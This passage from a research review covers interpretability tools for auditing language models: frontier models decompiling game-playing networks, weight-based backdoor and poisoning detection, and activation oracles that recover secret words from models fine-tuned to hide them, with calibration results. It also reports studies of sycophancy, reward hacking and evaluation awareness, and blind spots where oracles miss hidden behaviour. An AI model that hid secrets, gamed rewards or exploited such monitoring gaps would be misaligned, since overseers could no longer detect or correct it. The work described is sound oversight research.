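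Kabra and colleagues then trained the same kind of model to answer questions about unusual weights, and used its answers to look for backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger token. None of the networks it was trained on had a backdoor. Given one backdoored and one clean network, the model ranked the backdoored one as more suspicious 93% of the time for a standard type of backdoor, and 81% of the time across four types. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks.

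A simple statistic computed from the attention weights scored slightly higher than the language model on the standard backdoor (0.93 against 0.89). On a backdoor that mostly bypassed attention, the statistic fell to 0.52, close to chance, while the language model scored 0.74. The language model's advantage is therefore its consistency across backdoor types. Starting from the version that had learned to simulate transformers lowered the language model's score across all four types from 0.81 to 0.73, so being able to compute with weights didn't make it better at diagnosing them overall.

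### Frontier models reading game-playing networks

General-purpose language models can now read some small networks without special training. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute reproduced this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and asked whether models could also turn such a network back into a program.

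They gave the network to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, separately, along with the game's rules and source code. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. The researchers didn't enforce these restrictions technically, but another AI agent later checked that neither model had broken them. Both models wrote programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also gave the same explanation. In the first layer, two units encode the ball's direction and four compute where it will come down. The second layer then steers the paddle to that spot, regardless of the bricks.

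Two further results make it unlikely that the models wrote their programs from knowledge of Breakout without reading the weights. Both models reproduced the network's outputs even when the researchers told them nothing about the game. They also decompiled networks that played badly, including one that scored 1 point where Astra's scored about 500, and reproduced those networks' mistakes.

However, these networks were unusually easy to read because language models had written them. In Astra's network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 first-layer units did anything. Its second-layer units switched fully on or off, like conditions in a program. By contrast, a network trained by reinforcement learning for the same game used nearly all of its weights, most of them small.

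The researchers didn't report a matching program for any trained network. They tested only whether models could describe what such networks did. Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game in all 12 trials with four trained networks, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But much of this information is visible in a heatmap of the first layer, which shows where each kind of object appears on the board.

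To test whether Astra could recover more than a game's layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but thought that the player collected moles by stepping on them. In fact, the network whacks a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. In a game where a spaceship fires at a falling asteroid, Astra never noticed that the bullets came from the ship. It did better in only one of three runs on a shooting game, where it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots because the player never left the middle row.

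Astra's reading of language models was also shallow. The team trained pairs of models with 190 million parameters, one of which produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. Astra read the weights as plain text and could not run code. It picked out the poisoned model in all ten trials when the poison was present throughout training, but in only seven of ten when the poison came at the end. Guessing would get at least seven right about 17% of the time. Astra never found the trigger phrase or described the behaviour.

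### Which results hold for trained networks

Results on compiled or hand-designed networks may not carry over to ordinarily trained ones:

| What the method recovers | Best result on ordinarily trained networks |
|---|---|
| Weights, from ReLU boundaries | Many layers of image classifiers |
| Weights, from oversized copies | One hidden layer with up to 512 units, or three layers with 30 each |
| Connections, from recorded activity | None in these studies, which simulated networks with known connections |
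| Programs, with a decoder trained on Tracr | None |
| Programs, by simplifying an exact translation | Small transformers that also solve longer problems |
| Outputs, with a language model and external code | One-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters |
| Programs, with frontier language models | None, only descriptions that mostly cover layout |

Weight-recovery results are easy to check because the researchers have the true weights. Recovered programs are harder to check because a network trained by gradient descent has no known program to compare them with. Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that researchers can sometimes recover a program anyway, but they know only that their program predicts the transformer's behaviour, and another program might predict it equally well.

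These transformers would make a good next test for frontier models because their weights come from ordinary training and an independently extracted program is already available for comparison. If a language model produced a similar program from the weights alone, and that program also predicted the effects of interventions, the result would be much better evidence of transfer than another match on a network that a language model had written.

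## Activation oracles and how far their confidence can be trusted

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Someone who suspects a model is hiding something can record its hidden states and ask the oracle about them. The oracle takes hidden states from a particular run as input, unlike the decoders in *Weight Oracles*, which took a network's weights.

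In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on LatentQA, a 2024 method that earlier researchers had trained and tested only on narrow tasks. The oracle is a copy of the target model, the model under study, with a small set of additional trained weights. It works as follows:

1. The target processes a prompt, and the researcher records its hidden states at one layer for one or more tokens.
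2. The oracle gets a separate prompt, with a placeholder token for each recorded state and a question.
3. After the oracle's second layer, the code adds each recorded state, rescaled, to the oracle's own hidden state at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle's other layers run as usual, and it writes an answer.

If h is the recorded state and r is the oracle's own state, step 3 is

r_new = r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

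For example, r = (3, 4) has length 5, so h = (0, 20) and h = (0, 2) are both rescaled to (0, 5). Adding that to r gives (3, 9) in either case. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's hidden state but not its length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In about 60% of them, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after those whose activations were recorded. The rest asked about the target model's instructions or posed yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. Training an eight-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one graphics card.

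All the hidden states used in training came from the original model, but the main tests used copies that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In one test, the fine-tuned model gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tests of this general kind.

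### An inverse model without a posterior

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) and activation oracles both learn to work backwards by training on generated pairs. For an oracle, the training texts serve as the prior, and the target model is an exact simulator. The training losses are also similar, since a language model is trained to give high probability to the right text. With perfect training, the oracle's probabilities for different answers would form a posterior.

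In practice, an activation oracle gives its user a single sentence with no indication of how likely it is to be right. The underlying probabilities are hard to interpret because the oracle divides them among different wordings of the same answer. They could be calibrated only for questions and hidden states like those in training, but an auditor wants to use the oracle on a model with an unknown secret. This resembles NPE's coverage failures outside its training range. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often gives wrong answers and that they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

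### Measuring confidence on secret words

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether one can add a useful confidence score afterwards. They used four oracles, for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Each oracle had 20 target models, each with its own secret word. With 100 prompts for the target, such as "Hint me", and three questions for the oracle, this gave 6,000 samples per method and oracle.

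Without the hidden states, each oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it couldn't be right more than 5% of the time. All four oracles did better than that, so they must have got information about the word from the hidden states.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, here ten bins of equal width, and computes

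ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 answers given at 80% confidence were right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.20.

A decoder could get an ECE of 0 by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence, so the researchers also report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A decoder that always states the same confidence scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ordered, so a decoder can rank its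 answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

Torrielli and colleagues compared five kinds of confidence:

- Log probability uses the probability the oracle gave to the tokens of its answer.
- Agreement samples 20 answers with some randomness and uses the share that name the most common word.
- The stated number is the oracle's reply when asked how confident it is from 0 to 100.
- Label scoring asks for one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and uses the probability of "very high", whichever label is most likely.
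- Forced choice computes the probability of each of the 20 candidate words, rescales these to add up to 1, and picks the highest.

These are the ranges over the four oracles, with agreement at the standard sampling temperature of 1.0:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
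| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" almost every time, so its ECE of 0.78 is essentially its error rate. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stated number was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that the oracles inherit this overconfidence from chat models, which tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right. Label scoring partly avoids the problem because the probability of "very high" varied enough to carry some information, even though it was nearly always the most likely label.

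### Why a list of candidates helps

Forced choice, in which the oracle picks from 20 candidate words instead of answering in free text, raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for two. Of the wrong free-text answers, 98% to 100% named none of the candidates. The oracle wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or wrote nothing. In 32% to 48% of these cases, the oracle picked the right word under forced choice.

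Suppose the oracle gives "secret" a probability of 40%, "moon" 12%, "ship" 3%, and the other 18 candidates 5% between them. In free text, its most likely answer is "secret". Forced choice considers only the candidates, which total 20%, so "moon" wins with a confidence of 12/20, or 60%. Even when none of the 20 sampled answers named the secret word, forced choice found it about a quarter of the time, so the oracle had information about the word that its written answers didn't reveal.

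Of these methods' outputs, an oracle's distribution over 20 candidates is the closest to a posterior. For every oracle, at least 90% of the forced-choice answers in the more confident half were correct.

However, the true word was always on the list. If the true word in the example above had been "tiger" and the list had omitted it, forced choice would still have returned "moon" at 60%. The reported calibration therefore doesn't apply to an auditor whose list may be incomplete. A simple test would be to remove the true word and check whether confidence falls.

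Some questions have a complete list of possible answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether the target believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and compared the scores of the two answers. The researchers asked the question with the options in both orders to offset any bias towards the option named last.

### Without candidates or labels

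An auditor with some labelled examples can tune the sampling temperature of the agreement method. At low temperatures, the samples agree whether or not the answer is right, so confidence is too high. On Gemma-2-9B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.75 reduced the expected calibration error from 0.61 to 0.04. The best temperature differed between oracles, but five labelled secret words were enough to choose a reasonable one.

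Labels can also be used to fit a curve that converts any score into a better calibrated one. When Torrielli and colleagues fitted such curves on a random half of the samples, nearly every method was well calibrated on the other half. On Qwen3-8B, even the stated number's ECE fell from 0.58 to about 0.01, because the curve returned the average accuracy. The stated number's AUROC stayed poor, since rescaling a score doesn't change which answers rank higher.

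This test was too easy because both halves contained the same secret words. When the researchers fitted the curves on ten words and tested them on the other ten, the stated number's ECE on Qwen3-8B was still 0.22. For agreement at the standard temperature, the curve raised the ECE from 0.06 to 0.09. This oracle's accuracy ranged from 12% for "rock" to 83% for "moon", so a correction learned on some words can be wrong for others. The problem was smaller on the two 27B oracles, but splitting by word is still the better test because an auditor's next secret will always be new.

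Someone looking for an unknown hidden objective has no candidate answers or labels. For this case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among 20 answers sampled at the standard temperature, because its highest ECE over the four oracles (0.18) is lower than that of any other free-text method. They add that ranking matters more than calibration here, since the auditor will check the most confident answers first. Log probability needs only one answer and ranks about as well as agreement does on most of the oracles, but on Gemma-2-9B it ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about a third of pairs.

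Even these figures may be optimistic for an auditor without labels. For three of the four oracles, the researchers chose which layer to read by picking the trained layer with the highest accuracy, which requires knowing the answers. The choice mattered greatly on Qwen3.6-27B, where accuracy was 6% halfway through the network and several times higher three quarters of the way through.

### Answers rebuilt from the surrounding text

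A secret word never appears in the text, but in most other uses the text around the recorded tokens contains clues to the answer. An oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby tokens, so it may reconstruct the text and answer from that, which is called text inversion. It can also ignore the hidden states and answer from general knowledge.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, tried the released Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks and found that about half of the answers were too vague to check, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" for a maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, when the target model was working out how many ice cubes remained in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

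One of their experiments controlled for text inversion. The target received a puzzle that was either complete or missing a key fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers recorded hidden states where both versions contained the same words, for example "That means we only need to". The oracle reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing and 57% when something was. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs and never named the missing fact. The hidden states at those words may not have contained the information, and a probe could help establish whether they did.

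Another experiment changed the target's earlier reasoning so that it would reconsider its answer for a different reason. The oracle's explanation changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before the recorded tokens. On topics that Chinese models tend to censor, an oracle given no hidden states sometimes revealed more than an oracle that received them. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen and already knew the facts.

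The oracles also had some successes. When researchers pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracles detected the change before it was visible in the model's text. Given four possible reasons for a change in the target's reasoning, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few tokens. The test had only 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.

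### Better training and remaining blind spots

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix the vagueness and false details. The team included Karvonen and Nanda, who were involved in the earlier work. The most effective change was a new set of training questions. A language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might be answerable from the target's hidden states for that part. The researchers also trained on text the target had written, supplied hidden states from five layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the added states.

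Together, these changes raised the average score on their new benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. A score for avoiding false details rose from 69% to 85%. The specificity score rose only from 0.08 to 0.21 on the chance-adjusted scale. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate often.

Bauer and colleagues also dispute one of the earlier negative results. Jakkli and colleagues had asked whether the target's answer was sycophantic (followed the user's stated preference) and found an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to Qwen oracles answering "No" by default. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The default "No" can explain the earlier result only if Jakkli and colleagues computed their AUROC from written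 answers. Their study also used a larger model and compared only ten sycophantic runs with ten others, so the two results may not conflict.

More recent oracles support the more favourable view of sycophancy detection. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an oracle trained on a different mix of data had an AUROC of 0.83 for sycophancy and 0.81 for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Another mix raised the AUROC for reward hacking to 0.95 but lowered it for sycophancy to 0.76, so performance on one behaviour is a poor guide to performance on another.

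Bauer and colleagues also tested filtering answers by how often repeated samples agreed. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time. Keeping a word only when at least eight of ten samples agreed on it raised accuracy to 94%, but left an answer in only 19% of cases. The filter therefore discarded more than half of the correct answers the oracle could give.

Their most worrying result appears only in a footnote. They trained a comparison model on the target model's text up to the recorded point, without the hidden states, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence because they ran the comparison only once, early in the project. If the result held up, an oracle could still show what a particular hidden state contains, but someone monitoring a model might learn as much by reading its text.

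Starting the oracle as a copy of the target can create blind spots too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the hidden states from whether the oracle can put it into words. According to the researchers' summary, oracles trained on secret-keeping models could find the secret word but did not reveal it. Similarly, *Activation oracles significantly underperform* found that an oracle trained from a model that already had an unusual behaviour rarely identified it. An auditor may not have a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, so an oracle's failure to report a problem is weak evidence that there is none.

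### Explanations checked by intervention

If text inversion and prior knowledge can't explain a correct answer, the answer shows that the hidden states contained the information. It doesn't show that the target used that information, just as a probe could recover x2 from the toy network even though the output didn't depend on x2. The secret-word models use their word somewhere, since they give hints about it, but they may not read it from the layer the oracle examined. One could test this by swapping that layer's states between a "moon" model and a "ship" model and checking whether the hints change.

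In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models, the explainers, to predict the results of such interventions on a target model. In one task, the target completed facts like "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replaced part of its hidden state with the state from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In a second task, the target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict its answer without the hint. The researchers knew the correct explanations because they had run the interventions.

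They also asked whether a model explains itself better than another model does. These are the shares of completely correct explanations when the target was Qwen3-8B:

| Explainer | Replacing hidden states | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

The trained copy of the target did best on both tasks, but it may not need access to the target's internals for the second. It can answer the question without the hint, and because it started as a copy, it will probably give the same answer as the target. Replacing hidden states better tests whether an explainer can predict the effects of internal changes, and the copy's advantage there is smaller.

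A third task was to describe which inputs activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. There were no interventions to check these descriptions against, so another model read each description and predicted how strongly the direction would respond to each word of a text. Li and colleagues then measured how well these predictions correlated with the real activations. For directions taken from ordinary hidden states, the correlation was 0.50 when Llama-3.1-8B explained itself and 0.21 when Qwen3-8B explained it. But the older Llama-3-8B reached 0.49. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached only 0.13, or 0.34 if the researchers first trained a linear map between the two models' activations. An explainer apparently benefits from having activations similar to the target's, which a closely related model can have too. Li and colleagues also find that this similarity predicts how well an explainer does.

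### Explanations that can rebuild the activation

Both oracles and these explainers need training examples with known answers, which limits what they can learn to describe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such examples by using two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

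This provides a check on every activation without anyone having to know what the activation means. But a description can help rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader. The two models might use a word in an unusual sense, or the description might mostly repeat the surrounding text, which is often enough to predict much of an activation. False details could also remain if they have little effect on the rebuilt activation. A low reconstruction error shows that the text carries information about the activation, but its individual claims still need tests with known answers, such as the secret words.
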